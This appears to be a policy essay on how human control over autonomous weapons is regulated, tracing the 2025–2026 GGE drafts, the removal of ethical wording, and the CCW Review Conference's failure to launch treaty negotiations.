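| Standard | What it requires | Who can withdraw or change it | Who can check compliance | Does it bind anyone else? |
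|---|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Appropriate human judgement, plus senior review of some weapons | The Pentagon, or the president by order | Mostly Pentagon officials | No |
| British policy | Human involvement that suits the context | The British government | Mostly the Ministry of Defence | No |
| Anthropic's limits | No use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic; the customer can also change supplier | Mostly the customer | No |
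| US–China statements | Human involvement in, or control over, military uses of AI | Either government | Each government can check only itself reliably | No |

Anthropic's limit was the only one of these that clearly ruled out a kind of attack, but the company couldn't see whether its customer was following it. The directive provides more oversight, including named officials, tests and legal reviews. But it does not require the Pentagon to publish the results, so outsiders may not learn whether the reviewers rejected any weapons, or which ones.

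None of these commitments raises the legal minimum for other countries. They could become customary law only if states came to see them as legal duties, but the United States presents its directive as policy.

National standards can still spread through their wording, whether it is vague or precise. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted a principle that its staff would use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with AI. NATO's principles of October 2021 contain the same phrase, as quoted by The Cove. The Pentagon's directive also treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group of targets, but doesn't treat a model of tank as one. The GGE made almost the same distinction in September 2026. This suggests that a national policy can affect what other governments find acceptable, though it doesn't prove that the group copied the Pentagon.

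### Should higher standards stay voluntary?

The best argument for relying on voluntary standards is that no other state can block them. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, before the Geneva talks had begun. A government can also revise its policy whenever the technology changes, and include details about software testing or screen design that would be out of place in a treaty.

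Suppliers may know things about their models that governments don't. In an email to the Pentagon in January 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposed limits came from understanding its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". If a company knows that its model often mistakes farm vehicles for military ones, selling the model for choosing targets would be irresponsible, even if it were legal.

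But one supplier's refusal may not prevent the attack. If five companies could each provide the software for an autonomous weapon and one refuses, the military can buy from the other four. If the company that refused had the most reliable model, the weapon might make more mistakes. The refusal would help if it delayed the weapon until the technology improved, or if it persuaded others to change the rules. Anthropic's refusal may have helped persuade others. Liang connects the Senate's interest in new rules to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy, and the dispute made those changes much better known.

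Voluntary standards are also likely to be weakest in a desperate war. The directive openly allows for this with its waiver for urgent need. A government that keeps to a high standard cannot be sure that its enemy is doing the same, and its generals can use this to argue for a lower one. The civilians whom the standard protects mostly live in other countries, so they can't vote for the government that sets it or sue if that government weakens or drops it.

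If having a person look at each target is good but optional, it is reasonable to let each government decide whether to require it. But if commanders owe this check to the people they attack, as the strict version of the dignity argument implies, a policy that the attacker can waive is not enough.

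## How the negotiating text treats law and ethics

Only a treaty could set a standard that the attacker cannot waive. The closest text to a draft treaty is the set of elements that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted on 4 September 2026, after three years of work under its chair, Robert in den Bosch. States agreed that using autonomous weapons lawfully requires "control and human judgment". In the last few days of negotiations, they removed "ethical considerations" from the control provision.

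### From a "human element" to human control

The GGE's 2019 guiding principles, reproduced in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, begin by affirming that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's work. This makes ethics part of the talks but places no ethical requirement on commanders. Under another principle, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law.

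The group avoided calling this interaction "control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*, a newsletter from WILPF's disarmament programme, the United States, France, Russia and Britain objected to every reference to human control and accepted only "consideration of the human element". The 2019 principles therefore called only for the minimum human involvement the law required, without specifying how much that was.

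The first rolling texts required more human control than the legal minimum, at least as the United States understands it. According to Digital Watch's summary, the November 2024 version would have banned autonomous weapons operating without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The control could vary with the context, as in Britain's policy, but using a weapon without it would have been illegal even if the weapon obeyed every rule on distinction and proportionality.

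In the version of 12 May 2025, the concept was in the part of the text about existing IHL. This placement implied that the law already required such control. The American delegation denied this later that month. The disagreement was about what the law requires at minimum, not about whether to go beyond it.

The NGO Article 36 suggested a way around this. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it told delegates in mid-2025 that phrases like "meaningful human control" were an "overarching shorthand" for the human element, and that more specific rules about understanding the weapon and controlling where and how it operates would give them substance. This is sensible, because it matters less whether the phrase is itself a legal rule if states are required to take specific measures that ensure human control.

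### The text of December 2025

In early 2026, the GGE on LAWS discussed the rolling text dated 18 December 2025. It had five parts, which delegates called boxes. Under paragraph 6 of Box III, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law, in particular IHL.

The negotiating text treats human control as a means of complying with the law, so it requires only as much control as compliance needs. A government could therefore argue that less human control is appropriate as machines get better at applying the law. Someone who accepts the dignity argument could not agree, because it requires a person to consider the victim however accurate the machine is.

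The next paragraph mentions ethics as part of a measure about the chain of command. States should ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, and should ensure "due regard for ethical considerations". The text does not specify who should consider the ethics or which considerations count. "Due regard" means taking these considerations into account without having to act on them, so a commander would comply even if he considered whether it was decent to send a weapon after retreating conscripts and then sent it.

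The draft also uses "should" for the legal assessment. But the law binds commanders anyway, and another paragraph of the draft permits the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with IHL. The only similar support for ethics elsewhere in the draft was a paragraph in Box II that repeated the Martens Clause, which refers to humanity and public conscience.

The draft also treated control differently in two places. In Box III, control was necessary for obeying the law. In Box IV, it was one of several things that states should ensure "in addition to their legal obligations". The two are compatible because Box IV covers a weapon's whole life cycle, including the years of design and testing before any attack. But a government that opposed human control could cite Box IV as evidence that such control was voluntary. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the March session, recommended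 deleting the quoted phrase as part of turning the text into a binding instrument.

### Why the chair separated law from ethics

In den Bosch, the chair, explained the December changes to observers at an online meeting on 28 January 2026. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, lists "detangling legal and ethical obligations" among them. He had also moved human judgement and control from Box II to Box III, explaining that Box II covered existing IHL obligations and Box III covered obligations specific to autonomous weapons.

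Acheson records no separate reason for detangling law and ethics, but the chair's reason was probably similar, that readers should be able to tell which parts of the text are already law. A court can decide whether a commander checked a target but would struggle to decide whether the commander gave ethics enough weight. Mixing law and ethics might also weaken the legal duties, as J. H. Jackson warned about trade agreements.

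Separating the ethical phrase from the legal duties has a disadvantage for anyone who wants ethics in the text, because states can then delete the phrase without changing a legal duty.

Moving control to Box III conceded the American point that control is not itself an existing rule, but it also left room for requirements beyond existing rules. In substance, the December text was closer to the legal minimum than the November 2024 version. It prohibited the use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL, or whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It did not ban weapons that operate without human control, and one delegation at the January meeting asked for such a ban.

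Some of the measures in Box III went beyond the law. Under these measures, states should limit the number of engagements a weapon could undertake by itself and restrict its use to "military objects". For example, the law allows an attack on a civilian bus while soldiers are using it for transport, but under the December text a human would probably have had to aim that attack.

### The drafts of summer 2026

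The UN's disarmament office lists a new rolling text of 5 June and a draft report of 7 July (UNODA, 2026). In den Bosch told delegates in September that the text had been available to them since 5 June, so the July report probably repeated it with few changes. The control provision was now paragraph 36.

The July draft seems to have set a stricter ethical requirement than the December draft. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes a provision on the chain of command, under which a human could assess compliance with both legal obligations and ethical considerations. This provision dealt with law and ethics together again. It also went slightly further beyond the legal minimum, because assessing whether an attack complies with ethical considerations takes more than having due regard for them. However, this is Human Rights Watch's summary, and the draft itself may have been less firm.

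The July draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some observers had complained in January that such language was missing. Restoring it also made the text more demanding, since the laws of war do not list these as separate requirements.

But the text no longer included the restriction on targets, which moved it back towards the legal minimum. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for a stricter version that would allow attacks only on military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A warship remains a military objective, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be taking children home by the time the weapon strikes.

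The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It hoped these additions would ensure that the text "does not merely restate the provisions of IHL". Its reasons for the ban were mostly legal and practical. Such weapons might attack soldiers who were wounded or surrendering, police forces might adopt them, and criminals or terrorists might acquire them. In 2018 the ICRC had discussed dignity at length, but here it mentioned ethical concerns only in passing.

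### "Control and human judgement"

In August, in den Bosch suggested new wording for the provisions on control, spread over paragraphs 35 to 38. His version changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", gave context its own paragraph, 37, and moved the measures to paragraph 38. Under his paragraph 36, humans would exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with IHL. The UN's automatic transcript records the debate on these suggestions on 1 September.

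After the words were swapped, "human" described only the judgement. Israel welcomed this, because readers might take "human judgement and control" as a single idea that implied ongoing human control of the weapon. Norway was very sceptical of the swap, and considered even the old wording a major concession. Pakistan feared that someone might conclude that a machine could control itself. Its delegate argued that people take all the control measures, since only people limit the search area or set the target profile. Britain thought that human mechanisms were only part of the controls that compliance might require.

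Pakistan and Britain could both be right, because software that stops a munition from leaving a valley is a form of control, but a person chose the valley as the limit. Greece and Canada preferred the old word order but could accept the new one because the next sentence of the text made clear that humans exercise the control. That sentence meant the swap moved the text only slightly towards the legal minimum. Without it, a government could claim, as Crootof's imaginary State Z does, that the weapon's original programming was enough.

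Israel thought the condition in that sentence was too strict because it might require a human determination for each use. Pakistan objected that the condition was too weak, since a sincere judgement would satisfy it even if nobody could restrain the weapon.

Pakistan's criticism is stronger. The condition covers only half of the legal minimum, because it requires people to assess an attack's effects but not to be able to limit them.

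### Ireland's proposal and the air defence objection

To fill a gap in the negotiating text, Ireland proposed that humans make the necessary judgement and keep the capacity to act on it throughout the system's operation. The proposal stated that this did not imply constant direct human control.

Singapore objected that the word "throughout" seemed to imply constant control, which contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where missiles may arrive within seconds, too fast for a human to think and intervene meaningfully while the system is firing.

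Norway, by contrast, read the proposal to mean that if the law requires a judgement at a particular moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon then, but need not control the weapon the rest of the time. Norway suggested adding that humans must have this capacity "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

On Norway's reading, the air defence crew in case A would pass. Little that affects the crew's legal judgement is likely to change in the few seconds between detecting a missile and shooting it down, and the crew can switch the system off when airliners are due. The tank-hunting munition in case B could fail if it searched for ten hours and could not receive messages. If a drone showed the commander that refugees had walked into the search area in the third hour, the commander would have to reassess the attack but could not change or stop it. Singapore's example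 is therefore a good reason to clarify the word "throughout", but not to reject the proposal.

As first worded, Ireland's proposal probably asked for slightly more than the law does. Norway's amendment would have brought it back to roughly the legal minimum. Norway derives the duty to reassess from the existing duty of constant care, so on Norway's reading the proposal mostly spelled out the law. Israel had serious concerns about the wording and wanted the paragraph to focus on whether the use of a weapon was lawful, not on how people reached their decisions.

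Turkey, which shared the concern about constant control, stated for the record on the last day that "control and human judgement" should not be taken to require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the UN's transcript. Ireland, Norway and Pakistan had already accepted this. On this point, delegates were arguing more about how others might later interpret the text than about what they wanted.

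### The case for more

Panama made the most explicitly ethical argument in the debate. Its delegate described human control as a way to stop states from crossing a dangerous moral red line, and regarded it as the reason the GGE existed. On legal grounds, the delegate also argued that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions require a great deal of human reasoning, and that courts need to know who is responsible if an autonomous weapon's actions would amount to a war crime. But Panama did not ask for a separate ethical requirement and was ready to accept Ireland's wording.

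Bangladesh worried that the chair's phrase "directly or indirectly" could allow human involvement to be remote or merely procedural. It wanted people to judge the circumstances of the attack, not just make a general legal assessment. Nigeria asked for wording that would exclude nominal involvement. A general who signed one order a month authorising every launch in a province might exercise indirect control under the chair's wording, but would probably not meet the standard Bangladesh and Nigeria wanted.

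These requests would have made the text require more than the legal minimum as Israel sees it. Under stricter readings of Article 57, they would only have clarified the existing minimum, because the general's monthly order would hardly count as an assessment of any particular attack.

Two of Norway's three reasons for keeping the emphasis on human control concerned applying the law. The other, that humans should keep a central role in the use of force, sounds more like an ethical reason. Delegates who wanted more human involvement relied mainly on legal arguments. This makes sense under the consensus rule, because a government that accepts the existing law can reject a new ethical standard more easily than it can refuse to restate that law.

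However, legal arguments support only as much human control as the law requires. The duty of constant care, for example, gives a commander a reason to watch for refugees, but not to consider whether each enemy soldier has to die.

### Duties or options

The December text said that states "should ensure" human judgement and control through, "inter alia" (among other things), a list of measures. In August, the chair chose an opening for the list that Norway thought cleverly made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked turning essential safeguards into options.

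Canada did not think that the measures were existing obligations or that states had to take all of them. Israel called them practical tools and wanted the list to begin with "can include, where appropriate". It said that South Korea and the United States shared its understanding of the paragraph, although the United States regards some measures as always necessary under existing law.

The ICRC and Egypt took the opposite view. The ICRC said every autonomous weapon requires all the measures, though their details vary. It explained that "can" refers to what users must be able to do, such as deactivate a weapon, even if they never have to. Pakistan rejected a menu from which states could choose whatever suited them. It asked the group at least not to make the measures optional if it couldn't make them mandatory.

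The disagreement matters, for example, when an army launches a munition that has no self-destruct mechanism and that nobody can deactivate. The army has failed to take a required measure under the ICRC's reading, but has done nothing wrong under Israel's as long as the attack complies with IHL.

The chair's wording let both sides keep their interpretations. It moved the text closer to the legal minimum than "should ensure" had, because a government could now read the list as a set of examples. Israel's version would have moved the text all the way to that minimum.

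Israel also wanted to amend the chair's suggestion that a human must make or authorise certain changes to a weapon's mission. It proposed ruling out only changes that would violate IHL. For example, if a munition found no tanks in its search area, the chair's wording would require a human to approve a search of the next valley, but Israel's would not if the new search was lawful. Since the law already forbids unlawful attacks, Israel's version would have added almost nothing to it.

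The August suggestions also left out the limit on the number of engagements, which moved the text further towards the legal minimum. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for the limit to be restored. Norway accepted that the "scale" of an operation already covered it, but thought that requiring new authorisation after a certain number of engagements was a very practical way to keep a weapon within its commander's intentions.

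### The last two days

On 3 September, in den Bosch circulated a revised draft. He had deleted a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to the UN's transcript, some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might weaken obligations that states already had, so he left the matter to possible future negotiations.

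The chair also split one of the control measures in two, because some delegations thought its main point was at the beginning and many considered the rest essential. This was probably the measure on the chain of command. Two days earlier, Israel had said that combining the chain of command with an assessment of legal and ethical considerations was confusing, and had proposed keeping only the first sentence.

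Switzerland and Austria called the revised draft a minimum basis for going further, meaning the least they could accept politically rather than the least human involvement a rule should allow. According to the UN's transcript of that afternoon, India thought the paragraphs on the human role were in good shape, while Pakistan wanted more work on the main one. Norway said the chair might have found the only possible compromise, and that any further weakening would make the text hard to accept.

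The text changed again before its adoption the next day. Human Rights Watch reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final version dropped the reference to ethical considerations. In den Bosch did not mention ethics either when he summarised the adopted elements for states the following week.

| Version | Wording on control | Place of ethics |
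|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | States should ensure due regard for ethical considerations |
| July 2026 | Human judgement and control | A human can assess compliance with ethical considerations as well as the law |
| August 2026 | Control and human judgement | An assessment of legal and ethical considerations |
| Adopted in September 2026 | Control and human judgement | No reference to ethical considerations |

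Deleting the phrase moved the provision towards the legal minimum, but the deletion probably has little practical effect. Even the July draft did not define the ethical considerations or specify what should happen if a lawful attack failed the assessment. The symbolic loss may matter more, because states that want to restore the reference to ethics will now have to persuade the others to add it. The Martens Clause still offers an indirect way to bring in ethics because it is in the CCW's preamble, but lawyers disagree about whether it creates any duties.

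Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text refers only to IHL where earlier drafts had referred to international law more broadly. In den Bosch, however, described the adopted requirement in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* as control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The accounts may differ because different paragraphs of the text use different terms. The wording matters because Norway understood the broader phrase to include human rights law wherever it applies in war, and Shany and Shereshevsky see human rights law as a firmer basis than the Martens Clause for requiring human control. Israel had wanted to refer only to IHL to avoid bringing in obligations from outside it. The text moved towards the legal minimum on either account, but further if Human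 Rights Watch is right.

The requirements of predictability and explainability were also removed, according to Human Rights Watch. The UN's transcript shows that Pakistan had explained two days before the adoption why they mattered for human control. It said that a commander can judge an attack by its anticipated effects only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and that this judgement means little unless the weapon reliably behaves as predicted. It added that investigators need to be able to trace and explain what the weapon did after an attack. Russia did not respond directly to these points, but had said that it did not know what several of these terms meant or how to apply them in practice.

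Losing explainability is probably worse than losing predictability. According to in den Bosch, the adopted text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, which covers much of what predictability was meant to ensure. But if a munition hits a school bus, knowing how it usually behaves may not reveal why it hit the bus.

A week after the adoption, Russia told the other states that human control was an important part of complying with IHL, but that each state should decide on its forms and methods. In 2019, Russia had objected to any mention of human control. By 2026 it could accept the term, probably in part because the text let each government decide so much of what the term meant.

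## Why the gap makes a treaty harder to agree

In November 2026, two months after the GGE adopted its text, the members of the CCW met to decide whether to start turning it into a treaty. They settled for two more years of drafting. One explanation is that governments disagree about whether a treaty should stop at the legal minimum or include some of what they consider ethically desirable. As an argument, it has five steps:

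1. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty.
2. Some states will accept only a restatement of existing law, because they fear that ethical language would harden into new legal duties.
3. Other states want more than a restatement, because they fear that an agreed minimum would become a ceiling, the most that any army felt it had to do.
4. Both groups can therefore accept only wording that each can interpret in its own way.
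5. Such wording postpones the dispute instead of settling it.

The Seventh Review Conference, which ran from 16 to 21 November, is the best test of this argument so far.

### What governments proposed

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty quickly. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). They wanted negotiators to build on the elements the GGE had agreed in September, but did not list any prohibitions.

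Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The US government did not want a treaty and argued in a paper of 4 November that a non-binding instrument would be best, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the conference documents. It said states could revise such an instrument as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could make war less dangerous for civilians if armies used them properly.

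Russia argued that IHL already governed autonomous weapons. According to JURIST, it also cited an earlier paper in which it had asked the GGE to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

| Proposal | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
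| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature stays open | 2028 | 10 a year |

Most governments wanted negotiations. On 29 October the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution urging CCW members to move towards negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞. According to the ICRC, 164 states supported the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, which stressed that the problem was urgent. Support has stayed about the same while the request has become more specific.

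The count of 98 states at the Review Conference is harder to interpret because it includes states that are merely open to negotiating a treaty, although the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests firm support. This may explain some of the increase since August, when Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft. Still, 98 is about three-quarters of the CCW's membership of 128, and negotiations would probably have begun under majority voting.

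### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says Russia blocked the conference's opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they worked informally all week.

They spent much of the week weakening Schialer's proposal. The table follows Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

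| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
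| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Few delegates seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is itself a framework treaty. By 2:00 the proposal no longer committed anyone to a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

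Under the adopted decision, the GGE will consider how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, what measures would help states follow it, and whether states need to codify and develop it. In 2028 it will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. It must agree on that recommendation by consensus too.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the talks, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns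 on the risks of AI, told the press that consensus had produced an "empty agreement".

The Swiss have a point, because the GGE previously had only to collect elements for an instrument and must now write it. But the critics are right about their main concern, since the United States and Russia can still stop the GGE from recommending a treaty.

### Why block a treaty you needn't join?

The consensus rule allowed a few states to stop the negotiations, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to. A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, had 111 parties in May 2026, so some CCW members had not joined. The United States and Russia could therefore have let the other states write a treaty and then declined to join it.

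They may have expected a treaty to affect them anyway. Allies who fight alongside American forces might have to refuse to join some attacks. Voters and journalists might judge every army by the treaty's standard. Lawyers might eventually argue that the treaty's rules had become customary law. All three worries fit the claim that some governments fear new duties, although the first two do not depend on ethical language.

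The US government has long wanted the talks to explain existing law instead of adding to it. In its comments on the GGE's guiding principles, the US government (2020) asked the group to clarify what the laws of war require by considering how armed forces already use autonomous functions. According to Løvold, one heavily qualified draft sentence at the Review Conference suggested that a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" the law, with new rules only "where necessary".

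The deletion of ethical considerations in September is better evidence that states fear new duties. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report, based on three sources and documents, that American and Russian representatives removed several safeguards from the GGE's draft. The phrase was in a non-binding text and would have required very little, so removing it makes most sense if the representatives expected someone to use it later.

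That expectation was reasonable because the seven states wanted the September elements to be the starting point for a protocol, so a vague phrase in September could have become a treaty clause a year later. Human Rights Watch had also asked in January, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), that measures covering a weapon's whole life cycle not have "explicitly less weight" than the rest of the text, especially if the text became binding. A government that feared voluntary measures would become duties could cite such requests as evidence that some people openly wanted this.

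However, the objectors resisted "prohibitions and restrictions" as well as ethical language, even though such prohibitions and restrictions could have consisted entirely of existing rules. They seem to fear new duties in general, and ethical language is one possible source of them.

### Would a minimum become a ceiling?

An agreed minimum can lower standards in armies that do more than it requires. Suppose an army has two analysts check each target, and a new treaty requires only that a commander understand the weapon and the area. The finance ministry could ask why it is paying for the analysts. Under the consensus rule, states could raise the minimum later only if every state agreed, including those content with it.

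The evidence that this fear influenced the negotiations is mostly indirect. In a June 2026 paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to strengthen the chair's draft further and to launch negotiations on a protocol. It evidently did not consider every agreement good enough, but it did not ask states to reject a weak one.

In November, the supporters of a treaty behaved as if they feared no agreement more than a weak one. Any of them could have blocked the final wording, yet they gave up "protocol", then "negotiate", then "prohibitions and restrictions". The fear of a ceiling therefore can't explain why the conference failed to start negotiations.

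The gap may matter more in 2028, when states will have to accept or reject an actual text. A similar gap has divided the CCW before. In 2008, many states banned cluster munitions in a separate treaty. In 2011, the United States and other military powers supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have let states keep many of the same weapons. Dozens of states that held to the higher standard opposed the protocol, partly because it would have undercut the ban, and that year's Review Conference ended without adopting it.

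Unlike the opponents in 2011, who already had a stricter treaty to protect, states that want strict rules on autonomous weapons have none. They therefore have less to lose from a weak protocol, but also less to rely on if no protocol is agreed.

### What the ambiguous wording postponed

Rauf describes the legal status and content of the future instrument as "deliberately ambiguous". The GGE's 2023 mandate also left the instrument's nature open, which put off the question of a treaty until 2026. The new decision puts it off until 2028.

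The September and November wordings are ambiguous about different things. September's "control and human judgement" lets each government decide how much a human must do, which hides the disagreement about the minimum. November's "elaborate an instrument" leaves open whether the result will be binding. A government could want a binding treaty that contained only existing law, or a voluntary code full of ethical ideals. The argument about the gap explains September's wording quite well, but it explains November's only if governments resist binding rules because of what they expect those rules to eventually contain.

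### Banning some systems and regulating the rest

Many supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate how armies use the rest. The rules could, for example, limit where and for how long the weapons operate and what types of target they attack.

The structure itself is not very controversial. Switzerland's version, as Swissinfo describes it, would ban weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest so that humans keep control and bear responsibility. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles from the United States, Britain, Japan, Australia and six other states that also combine prohibitions with other regulatory measures, all "on the basis of" IHL.

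Governments disagree about what belongs in the first tier. If it contains only weapons that nobody could use lawfully, prohibiting them would not raise the legal minimum. The prohibition might still be useful, because engineers would know early on which designs to avoid.

The ICRC wants the first tier to ban unpredictable systems and systems that target people, and it would regulate all others to ensure human control (Stop Killer Robots, *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*). The ban on unpredictable systems is close to the existing duty to take precautions. According to the ICRC's working paper, as summarised by 日本時事新聞, this ban had wide support but was still not in the September text.

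The ICRC's ban on targeting people goes further than existing law. If a weapon could recognise surrendering and wounded soldiers as well as any human, it might be lawful for a commander to send it against a trench with no civilians for miles around, but the ban would forbid it.

Legal and practical reasons, such as the danger that a machine will miss a raised white flag, support the ban while machines make such mistakes. Justifying the ban even for the perfect weapon requires an ethical reason. The ICRC gives one when it objects to replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly called the targeting of humans by machines "a moral red line", according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

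Of the four test cases, the ban would clearly forbid only case C, the weapon that selects people by profile. The air defence system (A) and the tank-hunting munition (B) would fall into the regulated tier if they were predictable enough. Case D, in which an operator has 20 seconds to approve each person as a target, would fall outside the ban because a human formally selects every target.

Because the ban depends on what the weapon attacks, states could agree on it without first agreeing on what "meaningful human control" is. Some cases would still be hard, since an attack on a soldier riding a motorcycle targets both a person and a vehicle, and a tank has a crew. But these cases seem easier to settle by drafting than how much control is enough.

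However, clearer wording does not make the ban more acceptable to governments that accept only existing law. The ban would make a human decision before a machine kills a person, which many people consider ethically desirable, a legal minimum. It would also forbid a potentially very useful kind of weapon. Deen reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has credited drones with most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. Most of those drones probably had human pilots, but an army that relies on drones to stop infantry has an obvious reason to want ones that keep working when the enemy jams the radio link.

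### The rival explanation

Perhaps the conceptual dispute makes no difference, because the military powers would refuse any binding limit on a useful weapon, however clear its wording. On this view, they want the advantage for themselves and do not trust their enemies to give it up.

The US government has expressed a similar view, which Breaking Defense (2023) summarised as a fear that a treaty would hinder legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology in the countries that complied. It has also consistently preferred voluntary rules. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reported that Washington had rejected a binding agreement and proposed a non-binding code. By November 2026 the GGE's text had moved a long way towards the American view of the law, but the United States still wanted a non-binding instrument.

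Russia's behaviour also fits this explanation, because a quarrel about when the European Union may speak has nothing to do with human control. Reaching Critical Will notes similar disputes at earlier CCW meetings, where some states prevented substantial debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or blocking observers from participating. A delegation without instructions to negotiate cannot accept a definition, however good it is.

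The landmine treaty shows that clear concepts are not enough. Hardly anyone disputes what an anti-personnel mine is, and the treaty's wording has not changed since the states joined, yet several European states have recently left because of the threat from Russia. ThePrint mentions these departures as part of the difficult setting for the talks on autonomous weapons.

The two explanations make different predictions:

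| Situation | If the gap is the main obstacle | If military advantage and distrust are | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others offer a binding treaty that only restates existing law | The objectors accept it | The objectors refuse it | Nobody has made a clear offer |
| A non-binding text mentions ethics | The objectors remove it | The objectors mostly ignore it | They removed it in September 2026 |
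| The text moves towards the objectors' view of the law | They become more willing to accept a treaty | They do not | The United States still opposes a treaty |
| The military threat changes but the text does not | Positions stay the same | Positions change | European states left the landmine treaty |

The most informative test of whether ethical language is blocking a treaty would be to propose a binding one that only restated existing law. Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" came close, because it would mainly have specified and codified existing law. But it would also have allowed further rules "where appropriate", so a government that feared new duties could still have objected. Treaty supporters could learn more by offering a version without that clause. If the United States and Russia rejected it, it would be hard to keep blaming ethical language.

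September's deletion is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because a government that cared only about its weapons might also remove an ethical phrase in case it led to limits later. The instructions governments sent to their delegations would be stronger evidence, but governments rarely publish these while talks continue.

On present evidence, military interest and distrust probably explain the lack of treaty negotiations better than the gap does, but the gap better explains why the agreed text is so vague about human control. These causes also reinforce each other. A government that wants to remain free to use these weapons can say it is defending the law against people who would stretch it, which sounds more respectable than saying it wants the weapons. Closing the gap would remove this argument but might not change the government's vote.

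Distrust also affects governments that accept much of the ethical case. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without human involvement, according to 日本時事新聞. But it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and thought it important for every state with advanced technology to take part. Japan's neighbours Russia and North Korea voted against October's resolution, and China, another neighbour, abstained.

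### A binding minimum with a higher voluntary standard

States could put the legal minimum in binding articles and the ethically desirable standard in a separate voluntary part. For example, the binding articles might require commanders to be able to limit a weapon's effects, while the voluntary part encouraged armies to have someone watch every attack on people. Governments that fear new duties could accept the ethical language because it would not bind them. Others may fear that the legal minimum will become the most that is expected of armies, and they could cite the voluntary part to show that the minimum was never meant to be enough.

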